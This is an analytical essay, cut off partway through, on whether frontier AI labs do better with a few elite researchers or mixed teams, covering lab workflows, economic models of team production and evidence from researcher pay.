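# Talent composition in frontier AI labs: a few elite researchers or mixed teams?

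## Who does what in a frontier AI lab, and what is in dispute

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the best level yet reached. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs spend enormous sums on compute, the computing power used to run experiments and to train and run models, and they compete hard for people who can use it well. They disagree about who those people are. One view is that a few dozen exceptional researchers make nearly all the progress and that additional staff mostly slow them down. Another is that ideas produce no results without engineers, data workers, managers and many competent researchers, so a lab should build a mixed team of exceptional and capable people.

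To judge between these views, we need some idea of what the work involves. Labs guard the details, as the researcher Nathan Lambert notes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, and most of what outsiders know comes from interviews, job advertisements and a few open projects. These sources are enough to follow a single improvement through a lab.

### From an idea to a released model

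Suppose someone suspects that a change to the attention mechanism, the component that lets a language model weigh earlier words when predicting the next, would let the model learn as much from less compute. By convention, a research scientist decides whether the idea deserves an experiment. Huyen's *Research scientist vs. research engineer* loosely describes the role as coming up with original ideas, and says that it typically requires a PhD or first-author papers at leading conferences. The choice of experiments matters because they compete for the same chips. Jeff Dean, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an interview from the 2026 launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash, that many people run small experiments and present the results, and the group then tries combining the promising ones. Skill at choosing experiments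 and interpreting their results is called research taste.

The next step is to write the code. Huyen loosely defines a research engineer as someone who sets up and runs the experiments that test the ideas. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pre-training* lists sample projects very close to this example, such as speeding up new attention mechanisms and comparing the compute efficiency of different versions of the Transformer, the standard design for language models.

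The engineer tries the change on a small model first. Lambert gives unusually detailed figures for Tülu 3, which the research institute Ai2 released in November 2024. At least 80% of its experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and these typically ran on 8 or 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips for less than a day. About 19% used a 70-billion-parameter model and ran for two or three days. Only a handful used the 405-billion-parameter model, which took 256 chips several days each time. The team evaluated about 1,000 saved model versions in total. Tülu 3 was a modest project by frontier standards and covered only the later part of training, but the principle of using the smallest model that gives a reliable signal applies generally.

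Some gains seen in a small model shrink or reverse in a bigger one, so the lab scales the change up in steps. TIMEWELL, summarising a podcast by the OpenAI team behind the 2025 model GPT-4.5, describes "derisking runs" that began a year before the real training run. The team started from GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to be stable, added new elements one at a time and checked that each still helped as the scale grew.

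By now other teams have their own changes, and all of them have to work together in one model. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, who conducted the Gemini interview, called this a juggling act because a new capability often makes the model worse at something else, and the team has to make up the loss. A technical lead, usually a senior researcher or engineer, decides what goes in and may turn down an idea that works. In TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads pre-training for Gemini 3, speaks of a limited budget of complexity and says he will often take a slightly weaker version of an idea because it is simpler. He counts this as part of research taste, though it is a rather different skill from having the idea.

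Two kinds of manager work alongside the technical lead. A research manager hires people, assigns them to projects and sets priorities. A programme manager keeps track of who is waiting for what. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Research* (2026) makes that person responsible for planning compute across research and production, and describes the job as "connective tissue" between research, engineering and product teams.

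The next stage is the large training run, one complete process of fitting the model to data, which takes months for the biggest models. Most of it is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text. Data staff collect, filter and convert that text, and Anthropic employs senior engineers just to build the systems that process it. Infrastructure engineers build and operate the clusters of chips. At Anthropic they design clusters that take failing machines out of use and recover automatically. The engineering for one model does not fully carry over to the next. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same software as GPT-4. Staff also have to monitor each run. Anthropic warns applicants for one such post that it is "highly operational" and that launches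 can mean evening and weekend work.

Borgeaud says perhaps 150 to 200 people work on Gemini pre-training day to day, across data, model design, infrastructure and evaluation. In May 2024 Anthropic's head of training, Nick Joseph, managed a team of just over 40, according to 80,000 Hours. The figures come from different companies and years and may not count the same jobs, but both teams are larger than a handful of people.

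Pre-training yields a raw model that continues text. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant by showing it good answers and rewarding it for producing more of them. At Anthropic, research engineers take the raw model through this whole sequence. A lab makes only a few big pre-training runs a year and has to fit improvements into those, while it can improve post-training more or less continuously. Lambert says the main bottleneck in post-training is compute, followed by a shortage of people willing to grind through one data experiment after another. He thinks data work is often the most impactful part of the whole process and among the least glamorous.

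Evaluation staff build the tests that show whether any of this helped. They are also involved in every earlier step, since nobody can judge a small experiment without a measurement. Oriol Vinyals, another Gemini co-lead, told The Transcript Desk that evaluation had been surprisingly difficult, partly because test questions leak into training data and partly because scores have to match what users care about. Frontier labs aim at hundreds of tests, compared with about ten for the Tülu team, and that many tests need coordination. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Model Evaluations* makes one person responsible for tracking which tests are ready and for setting up displays of scores during training, so that staff can step in early.

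The last stage is deployment, when engineers put the model on the machines that serve users and keep it fast and available. Anthropic has another programme manager for this stage, whose duties span research, engineering, product and infrastructure, according to its *Technical Program Manager, Launches*. Google gives its hardest AI launches to the Smokejumpers, a group of engineers and product experts it introduced in *In our latest podcast, hear how the “Smoke Jumpers” team brings Gemini* (2026).

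### Job titles are a poor guide

The labs do not clearly separate research from engineering. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* advertises all three titles as one post. Anthropic tells applicants in *Shape how AI meets the world* that its engineers do a lot of research, its researchers do a lot of engineering, and all its papers have engineers among their authors, often as first author. About half its technical staff have PhDs, and about half had no machine learning experience before they joined. The number of "research scientists" is therefore a poor guide to how a lab divides its work, and a PhD does not reliably identify the elite.

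Tasks are a better unit, and Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty of them. Epoch, a research group, modelled the list on O\*NET, the database economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. It wrote its own list because O\*NET's entry for computer researchers is too vague to be useful (its first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software"). Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the list, gives the six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run" includes watching training runs and restoring one that has gone wrong, keeping large clusters healthy, and keeping the service that answers users stable. The list also includes judgements, such as whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe. Epoch also rates how far AI already automates each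 task.

Epoch considered sorting the tasks by stage of training but decided against it, partly because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, would appear in every stage. In an earlier set of interviews, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers made finer distinctions, separating planning a research direction from planning a single experiment, and building a prototype from making an established system faster. Someone can be excellent at one task in either pair and average at the other.

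Most work other than choosing ideas falls into execution or coordination roles. Execution roles turn a chosen idea into a working result through research engineering, infrastructure, data work, evaluation and running experiments. Technical leads, research managers and programme managers hold coordination roles, deciding who works on what and fitting the pieces together. A task list doesn't show which of these matter most. Choosing an architecture is one entry among sixty, but a bad choice can waste the work on all the others.

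### Four questions inside one dispute

People who favour the elite view often speak of talent density, the share of a team's members who are exceptionally able. Talent mass is the team's total ability. The two can move in opposite directions. If a team of 20 with 10 exceptional members hires 30 competent people, its density drops from 50% to 20% while its mass rises. Firing the ten weakest members of a team raises its density but adds no ability. Whether either change helps depends on several questions that people in the dispute tend to conflate.

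One dispute is over how much researchers differ in ability. *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist and published by Brookings in early 2025, relays an AI technologist's remark that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number had since grown. Even if the estimate was right, it shows only that such people were scarce. Few people have had the chance to train a very large model because few organisations can pay for one, and some of those 100 may be rare mainly because they worked at one that could. That would make them expensive to hire without making them ten times better than the next person given the same chance.

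A separate matter is how abilities combine. They might add up, they might multiply, or only the best person's might count. Take two teams of three, and give each member an invented score for ability:

| How abilities combine | Team with one star (10, 1, 1) | Even team (4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| They add up | 12 | 12 |
| They multiply | 10 | 64 |
| Only the top counts | 10 | 4 |

Every row has the same people, but which team is better depends on the rule. All three rules seem to apply somewhere in a lab. In the search for a better attention mechanism, one excellent idea makes up for any number of poor ones, as long as somebody recognises it. Filtering documents is closer to addition. The big training run looks more like multiplication, because corrupted data or a failing cluster can ruin it however good the architecture is. A conclusion about the best team for one of these jobs therefore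 doesn't generalise to the whole lab.

Team size also matters, because every new member brings some ability but needs information from the others. A team of 20 contains 190 pairs of people, and a team of 200 contains 19,900. No lab needs every pair to talk, so the amount of coordination needed depends on how cleanly managers can divide the work. In Interconnects, Lambert advises letting teams grow only where they do not have to design things jointly. By his account, the teams that acquire data and write evaluations can expand easily, but the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data seemingly cannot. If he is right, no single size is best for a lab, and a small core inside a large organisation is compatible with both camps' slogans.

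It is also unclear which supporting roles a lab needs, because a task can be essential without requiring a dedicated employee. Somebody must watch a training run overnight, for example, but that could be a specialist or the researcher who designed the model. The benefit of using a specialist depends on what else the researcher could do with that time. However, the researcher might notice something in the run that a specialist would miss, and would not have to explain the design to anyone.

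A small team is not necessarily an elite one, but much of the argument treats the two as the same. A small team can communicate quickly and work in one room even if its engineers are average, while a large lab can hire very selectively and still make decisions slowly. Team size also depends on how new the work is. Tülu 3 has more than 20 authors, most of them researchers, because many of the techniques were unknown when they began. Lambert thinks that two to four focused engineers, not necessarily stars, could apply the same approach now.

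### Why the evidence is hard to read

No experiment has randomly assigned staff to frontier labs to test how talent composition affects results. An ideal test would give two labs the same compute, data and money, then staff one with a few stars and the other with a mixed team. The few existing labs differ in all of these respects at once. Compute is the most serious complication. Lambert calls it the largest factor in whether a training effort succeeds, and a lab that can afford more chips can usually also afford more famous researchers.

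Before 2023, Google had two AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, each building large models. Dean argued in a half-page memo that this split the company's best ideas and its compute between teams that barely collaborated. Google merged the groups, and the strong Gemini models followed. But the merger pooled the researchers, the chips, and the infrastructure and data teams, so it is impossible to tell from the models how much each contributed.

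Selection adds to the difficulty because able people join organisations that are already doing well. A successful lab attracts investment, buys compute and then has its pick of applicants, so the exceptional researchers at the best labs may be a result of success rather than its cause. The bias can also run the other way. If a rich company that has fallen behind hires stars to catch up but stays behind, the stars will look less useful than they are. Natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a sudden death changes a team for reasons unrelated to its performance, avoid much of this bias. The best-known ones come from academic science, where the teams were smaller and were not training frontier models.

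## Economic models of how abilities combine in a team

Nobody can run the ideal experiment, but formal models can at least show what a lab's work would have to be like for a few elite researchers to outperform a mixed team, or the reverse. Six models are relevant. Most predate the frontier labs, and each makes a different assumption about what happens when people of unequal ability work together.

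### When one mistake spoils the product

The space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather made one kind of component, a seal called an O-ring, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, begins with this accident and builds a model of products that a mistake in any one task can ruin. He defines a worker's quality, q, as the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who works perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise destroys the product, or someone who always knocks 5% off its value. If workers make mistakes independently, expected output is

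k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital, α measures how much capital matters, n is the number of tasks and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when nobody makes a mistake. Because the q's multiply, a firm cannot replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. Kremer's examples include chefs and quarterbacks.

Suppose eight people are split into two teams with four tasks each, and output depends only on the q's in the formula. Four people have a q of 0.95 and four have a q of 0.70. If one team gets all the strong people, it produces 0.95⁴, or 0.81 of a perfect product, and the other produces 0.70⁴, or 0.24, for a total of 1.05. If each team gets two strong and two weak people, each produces 0.95² × 0.70², or 0.44, for a total of 0.88. Sorting people by ability raises total output by about 19%, with no change in anyone's q.

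This happens because a strong person is worth more among strong colleagues. Replacing a 0.70 member with a 0.95 member adds 0.21 to a team where everyone else is 0.95, but only 0.09 to a team where everyone else is 0.70. Economists use the term "complements" for inputs that raise each other's value. The firm with the best staff will pay the most for the next good person, so in a competitive market people of similar skill end up together, and small differences in skill become large differences in pay.

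Every task counts equally in Kremer's basic model, so a lab needs excellent people cleaning data and watching the cluster as much as it needs them choosing experiments. Kremer notes that secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, as one would expect if firms want high quality in every role. He also calculates that if quality halves in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%, and so does the benefit of improving anyone else. On these assumptions, a lab that hired brilliant researchers but skimped on infrastructure and data would waste most of what it paid for the researchers.

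The model doesn't imply that small teams are better either. The number of tasks depends on how many things can go wrong with the product, and quality matters more as that number grows. In a chain of sixty tasks, workers with a q of 0.99 retain 55% of the product's value, while workers with a q of 0.95 retain 5%. Skilled workers also waste less of the capital they use, so Kremer finds that firms should give them more of it. In a lab, this would mean giving the strongest team the most compute, which would make it harder to tell how much of that team's success came from its members.

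In one variant of the model, workers can catch a faulty item before anyone puts more work into it. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's studio, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if the figure was acceptable. In this variant, the best people belong at the end, where a mistake destroys the most work. Suppose an item is worth 10 after an early stage and 100 after the last, and the two workers have q's of 0.95 and 0.70. Assigning the better worker to the last stage is worth 22.5 more than the reverse, which is (100 − 10) × (0.95 − 0.70).

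OpenAI's derisking runs are checks of this kind. A failed small experiment may waste a day on a few chips, while an error in the final run can waste months. If this variant is right, a lab should put its most reliable people on the final run and on deciding what goes into it, though most people imagine star researchers in other roles.

### When only the best idea counts

Now suppose the same scores measure the quality of each person's idea, and the team uses only the best one.

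| How abilities combine | Sorted teams | Mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Every task must go well | 0.81 + 0.24 = 1.05 | 0.44 + 0.44 = 0.88 |
| Only the best idea counts | 0.95 + 0.70 = 1.65 | 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 |

The answer reverses because a second person rated 0.95 adds nothing to a team that already has one, so that person is better placed on the other team. The members are now substitutes, meaning that more skill in one makes up for less in another. Kremer describes the same reversal for an aeroplane with a pilot and a backup. If the backup matters only when the pilot fails, the best arrangement pairs the most skilled person with the least skilled.

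Both rows divide a fixed group of people between two teams, whereas a lab decides whom to hire and what to pay. A lab with unlimited money would hire the 0.95s in either case, but their value to the lab differs. If every task must go well, the fourth strong hire is worth two and a half times as much as the first. If only the best idea counts, the first strong hire is worth a lot and the fourth is worth nothing.

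That last conclusion is too strong for real research, since nobody has ideas of constant quality. Suppose instead that a strong researcher has a 10% chance each year of finding a particular improvement and an ordinary one has a 2% chance. The sorted teams then have a 34% and an 8% chance of finding it, and the mixed teams have a 22% chance each. Mixing is still better, but only slightly, with an expected 0.44 teams finding the improvement compared with 0.42 under sorting. Five ordinary researchers are also almost as likely to find it as one strong researcher, so headcount can replace talent in a search for rare discoveries if the lab has compute for all the attempts, someone recognises a success, and the five don't all try the same thing.

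Hunting for a bug fits this case, as does the search for a better architecture, because only one person has to find the answer. Running the service that answers users is closer to Kremer's chain, as is the final training run. Post-training has elements of both. Staff can discard a failed data experiment with little loss, but they then have to combine the successful ones in one model, where one improvement may undo another.

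A lab can also make a task less fragile. Anthropic's clusters recover automatically from a failing machine, so one fault need not ruin a run. Review can similarly protect against human error. If two people with a q of 0.70 work on each task, and the task fails only when both of them fail, it succeeds 91% of the time. A chain of four such tasks succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 24% before. This takes eight people instead of four, and it works only if the two people on a task don't make the same mistakes. *O-ring and foolproof sectors* (Collins, 2013) discusses the economist Garett Jones's version of Kremer's model, which includes both fragile and "foolproof" work. Much of the engineering in a lab is an attempt to make fragile tasks more foolproof.

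Most labs probably face both rules at once. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines weak links and superstar effects in one model to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. The equivalent in a lab would be several projects that each need every task done correctly, when the lab needs only one project to succeed. With the eight people above, and q as the chance of doing a task correctly, the sorted teams have an 86% chance of at least one success and the mixed teams have 69%. So a lab can have good reason to concentrate strong people on one project even if only its best result matters.

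### When staff can ask an expert

In the calculations so far, everyone on a team had the same kind of job. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) instead models people who specialise by difficulty. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the others to specialists. This arrangement is natural when it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem, and it saves workers from learning things they would rarely use.

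Suppose workers can solve 80% of the problems they meet and pass the rest to an expert, who answers each question in a quarter of the time a worker spends on a problem. In the time 20 workers each handle one problem, they pass up four, which the expert can answer in the same amount of time. One expert can therefore support 1/(0.25 × 0.2) = 20 workers. If the expert can answer every question, the group of 21 solves 20 problems in that time. Working separately, they would solve 17, with the workers solving 16 and the expert one.

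The size of the group depends heavily on how much the staff can do alone:

| Share of problems staff solve alone | Staff one expert can support |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 |
| 60% | 10 |
| 80% | 20 |
| 95% | 80 |

I think this is the clearest theoretical case for a mixed team, because the expert and the staff each make the other more valuable. The staff's skill still matters, since better staff ask fewer questions and let the same expert support more people. It also suggests that a lab needs a different mix as its methods mature. Most problems go to the expert when nobody yet knows how to do something, so the group has to stay small until the methods become familiar. The expert can then support far more people.

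Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, extend the model to people of unequal ability. In their version, this kind of organisation narrows pay differences among workers but widens them among the most skilled people, whose knowledge now reaches a whole team. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, fitted the model to data on American lawyers and estimated that organising work this way raises their output by at least 30%.

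It is less clear that labs resemble law firms. The workers in the model know when they are stuck, but an engineer who sees a small irregularity in a training run may not realise that a senior researcher would want to hear about it. The expert in the example also spends all day answering questions. If that person has the lab's best ideas, supporting 20 people leaves no time to develop them.

### What coordination costs

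Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the classic account of coordination overhead in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone on a project has to coordinate with everyone else, n people have n(n−1)/2 links between them, which is 66 links for 12 people, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000.

Suppose each link takes 12 minutes of both people's time in a 40-hour week. On a team of 12, each person spends a little over two hours coordinating. On a team of 100, each spends almost 20 hours, so the team does the work of about 50 people, and adding another person would not increase output. On a team of 1,000, each person would need about 200 hours a week to coordinate. Real organisations of that size avoid this by having managers divide the work.

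Brooks's preferred solution was the surgical team, an idea he took from his IBM colleague Harlan Mills. One lead programmer, the "surgeon", designs and writes the program. A deputy knows all the code and argues over the design, and eight others handle testing, tools, documentation and administration. Brooks thought a project could employ 200 people this way while coordinating only the 20 surgeons, which removes about 99% of the links. Garicano's model also combines a star with support staff, but there the staff do most of the work and the expert deals with the exceptions.

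Large teams are slowed by conversation, duplicated work, and steps that can't start until others have finished. Economists often combine these effects in one number, the parallelisation penalty, by assuming that output grows with the number of staff raised to some power below 1. With an exponent of 0.4, near the low end of what people assume, 50 times the staff gives 50^0.4, or about 5 times, the output, so the average person produces a tenth as much as before. With an exponent of 0.7, the same expansion gives about 15 times the output.

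A harsh penalty on team size can make individual ability extremely valuable, depending on what causes the penalty. If doubling everyone's speed doubles output, a lab with an exponent of 0.4 would need 5.7 times the staff to match that, so 20 people working at double speed would equal about 113 ordinary ones. This is probably the best mathematical argument for talent density. Faster people escape a penalty caused by meetings and waiting. But if the penalty arises because people keep finding the same few ideas, researchers who work twice as fast will also run out of ideas sooner. Doubling everyone's ability is then like doubling the staff, and raises output by only 32%.

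### When different people beat the best people

Similar people are more likely to find the same ideas. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an employer who tests 1,000 capable applicants and can hire either 20 of the top scorers or 20 people at random. They argue that the random group can be better.

Their simulation has 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a list of three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as (1, 4, 11). This one looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same four points ahead, then eleven, and repeats the list until no step leads to a higher value. In a team, each member starts where the previous one got stuck, and the search ends when everyone is stuck. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten individually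 best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while teams of ten random solvers reached 94.53. The best solvers tended to have similar lists, so they got stuck in the same places.

But the individuals in this simulation were almost equally good. In a representative run, the best averaged 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so we can learn little from the result about a lab where some researchers may be several times as productive as others. The random team's advantage also halved when the teams grew from 10 members to 20.

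Hong and Page support the simulation with a theorem. It assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the optimum, that for any solution short of the optimum at least one solver can improve it, and that there is a single best solver. Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are group sizes for which a randomly drawn group beats an equally large group of the best solvers from a larger random draw.

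The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs an extra condition, that no two solutions have the same value. More importantly, it relies on copies of the same solver. In Thompson's example, each throw of a die picks one of six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and all six together always find the optimum. Ten thousand throws will pick the best solver well over 50 times, so the "best 50" are 50 copies of one solver, who get stuck as often as a single copy does. The theorem therefore shows that a team containing everyone beats a team of identical people, which is not a choice any employer faces.

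Thompson also reproduced the simulation and found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, was responsible for the result. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* disputes this and argues that the disagreement shows a need to be clearer about how to measure diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but her discussion of randomisation valuable.

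In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues built diverse teams differently, by repeating as few step lengths as possible, and these teams beat random ones at every setting they report. Thompson's measure, taken from Hong and Page, treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps, which may explain why she got the opposite result. Grim and colleagues explain that a team does well when its members have many different things to try between them, which I find convincing.

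Grim and colleagues also showed that whether the best solvers beat a random team depends on the problem. When neighbouring points have unrelated values, a solver's score on one circle is almost unrelated to its score on another (correlation 0.16), so the "best" solvers are mostly lucky. Grim and colleagues then smoothed the values so that they rose and fell gradually. Even slight smoothing raised the correlation to 0.89, and with somewhat more, teams of the best solvers beat random teams, though by small margins such as 0.760 to 0.756. Random teams came out ahead again when solvers had a wider range of step lengths to draw on. When all the members searched at once and then continued from the best point anyone had found, teams of nine did best with three or four experts.

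That ratio is a poor guide to hiring. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that the models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability. Tests on people have given mixed results. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Krause and colleagues confirmed the prediction when participants guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

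The argument still supports a narrower warning about selection. If a lab gives all its applicants the same test, or recruits them all from the same few teams, it may hire ten people who would all try the same things. This matters less if research taste is a general skill, because then the people who chose well what to try on the last model will also choose well on the next.

### When the remaining ideas are out of reach

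Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from a different limit on what more workers can achieve. They work at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, and they wanted to explain why AI agents were improving algorithms on their own and yet not replacing researchers. They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of them, while agents work faster but can reach only the lower share, λ. The share of apples still on the tree is

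λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

where h is the amount spent on human search times the rate at which humans find apples, and a is the same for agents. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high apples, which only humans can pick, so a does not appear in it.

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and find those four times as fast as humans for the same money (rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit of spending). The shares picked are then:

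| Units spent | Agents only | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 39% |
| 2 | 49% | 63% |
| 4 | 50% | 86% |

Agents outperform humans at one unit each, but humans do better at two units each. With these numbers, the best plan is to spend the first 0.55 units on agents and the rest on humans.

The same algebra applies if the limited searchers are people. If a lab hired competent researchers who know the standard methods, they would quickly find what those methods can find. A hundred more with the same training would then find very little, even if they coordinated perfectly. In the earlier search example, by contrast, five ordinary researchers could replace one strong one because everyone was able to find every improvement. The basic model also leaves out learning, which may let ordinary researchers find improvements they previously couldn't.

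Cunningham and Shetty give examples of low and high apples. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on training a small language model for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to reach a set standard by about 11%. Most were adjustments to existing settings. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, human researchers introduced Muon, a new method for updating a model's parameters, which alone cut training time by 21%. These examples date from early 2026 or before, and in Cunningham and Shetty's model each new generation of agents can reach higher apples.

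The shape of the tree probably varies between kinds of work within a lab. Cunningham and Shetty think pre-training has relatively more high apples, because testing a change at scale is slow and expensive and may require deep thought. Improving the prompts and software around a finished model is easier, since anyone can try many variations cheaply. If they are right, a lab needs researchers with unusual reach more in pre-training than in work on prompts and software. They present this as a rough guess, and their model leaves out the limited supply of compute for experiments.

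### How to tell which model fits

All six models are internally consistent (Hong and Page's theorem once corrected), so only observation can decide between them. Someone with access to a lab's records could look for the following:

| Model | What one would see in the lab if it fits |
|---|---|
| Every task must go well | Single faults, in any role, explain most failed projects. A better researcher adds most where the engineers and data staff are also excellent. |
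| Only the best idea counts | A few experiments produce most of the gains, and failures cost little. A second star on the same problem adds little. |
| Knowledge hierarchy | Staff solve most problems alone and recognise the ones they can't. Work stalls when senior people have no time for questions. |
| Coordination costs | Output per person falls as a group grows, even if the newcomers are as good as the existing members. It falls less where managers have divided the work cleanly. |
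| Diverse problem solvers | The top-ranked people get stuck on the same problems, and lower-ranked colleagues with other methods solve some of them. |
| Apple-picking | More people with the same training find less and less, while someone with greater reach still finds large improvements in the same system. |

When output per person falls in a growing lab, it is hard to tell from outside whether coordination is taking more effort or the reachable ideas are running out. One way to distinguish the two would be to split a large group into halves that rarely talk. If coordination was the problem, the halves should together produce more than the whole group did. If reachable ideas were running out, both halves will mostly come up with the same ones.

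## How much better the best researchers are: pay, surveys and estimates

The case for an elite team in the economic models depends on how much better its members are than everyone else. The scores in the examples above, such as 0.95 against 0.70, were invented, and no lab has published real ones. Any estimate has to come from what labs pay, how they divide their money between staff and compute, or the guesses of people who work there.

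### What labs pay

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough figures for pay. An AI postdoc, who has a PhD and a temporary university job, earns about $50,000 a year. Most researchers at frontier labs earn around a million dollars, and the superstars earn over $30 million. The superstar figures are the least certain because they come from news reports.

The superstars' $30 million is 600 times a postdoc's $50,000, but a good part of that gap has little to do with ability. A junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A postdoc who takes such a job earns seven times as much without having become any better at research. Colleagues who earn $1 million make about three times as much as the junior scientist, and the superstars make 30 times as much as those colleagues. Pay also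 varies between labs. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, pays its junior researchers $100,000 to $200,000, about half what the American labs pay after adjusting for purchasing power.

Even the factor of 30 need not reflect a large difference in ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect", in which a slight advantage brings an enormous income. It requires that one person's work reach a large market and that a larger quantity of somewhat worse work be a poor replacement for it. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds but got far more attention than the runner-up, and two slower runners can't combine into a faster one. By contrast, a slightly better plumber can still fix only one sink at a time. Epoch AI finds that an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4.

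Labs clearly meet the first condition, since a few models serve all their users. Suppose that hiring one researcher instead of the next-best candidate raises revenue by 0.5%. That is worth $100,000 a year at a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million and $100 million a year at a lab with $20 billion, although the researcher is no better. The researcher's share of that depends on how many other labs are bidding.

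The second condition is more doubtful. Epoch AI illustrates it with a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. The star is only 50% better, but no number of very good researchers can replace the star, because they all end up with the same two insights.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the very good researchers all learn from the same two experiments. If each learned from two at random, a pair would learn from an average of 3.6, more than the star does. The comparison also depends on what the star is good at. If the star chooses better experiments, extra colleagues are a poor replacement, because the lab can still run only ten. If the star is better at interpreting results, the lab can show the same ten results to any number of people, and one of them may see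 what the others missed. Research taste includes both skills, but the superstar argument is much more convincing for choosing experiments.

### What else a high salary pays for

Labs also pay more because they believe they are in a race. Epoch AI suggests that the prize might be automating much of human labour, which could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the prize is $10 trillion, a researcher who raises a lab's chance of winning it by one in 100,000 is worth $100 million to that lab, the size of the packages that Meta allegedly offered. Such spending can go well beyond what benefits society, as when traders pay huge sums to trade slightly faster than their rivals.

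Researchers who leave a rival also take know-how with them, including the results of experiments that would be very expensive to repeat. Someone who knows that a promising method fails at large scale can save a new employer the expense of testing it. This knowledge makes the person valuable, but it isn't a sign of exceptional ability, since a less able teammate may have it too. The advantage probably doesn't last long. Epoch AI points out that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A lab that hires for know-how may therefore gain a head start of less than a year.

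Many top researchers also manage teams. Epoch AI notes that Noam Brown, one of OpenAI's best-known researchers, recently described himself as a manager. Some of the apparent premium for brilliant research is therefore pay for coordinating others, and a manager's value depends on having capable people to manage.

Finally, salaries are small beside compute budgets. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute for research. A salary of $30 million is 0.3% of that, so a researcher who makes the compute 0.3% more productive covers the cost. This is a good argument for paying for quality, but it applies to execution roles too. An infrastructure engineer who gets 1% more work out of the same chips is worth $100 million a year to this lab. If such engineers earn much less than star researchers, it is probably because they are easier to replace. Pay depends on how hard someone is to replace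 as well as how much the work matters, so a modest salary doesn't show that a lab could do without the role.

For these reasons, pay is a poor measure of ability. It does show that labs think the best people are very valuable to them, though Epoch AI acknowledges that the labs might be wrong about this.

### Can more people make up for less compute?

Rosen's second condition depends partly on compute. If a lab can't run any more experiments, additional researchers may have little to do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far one can replace the other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assume that a lab's research effort is

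(γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is staff and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is high, a lab that is short of compute can make up for it with staff. If σ is zero, the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs cars and drivers.

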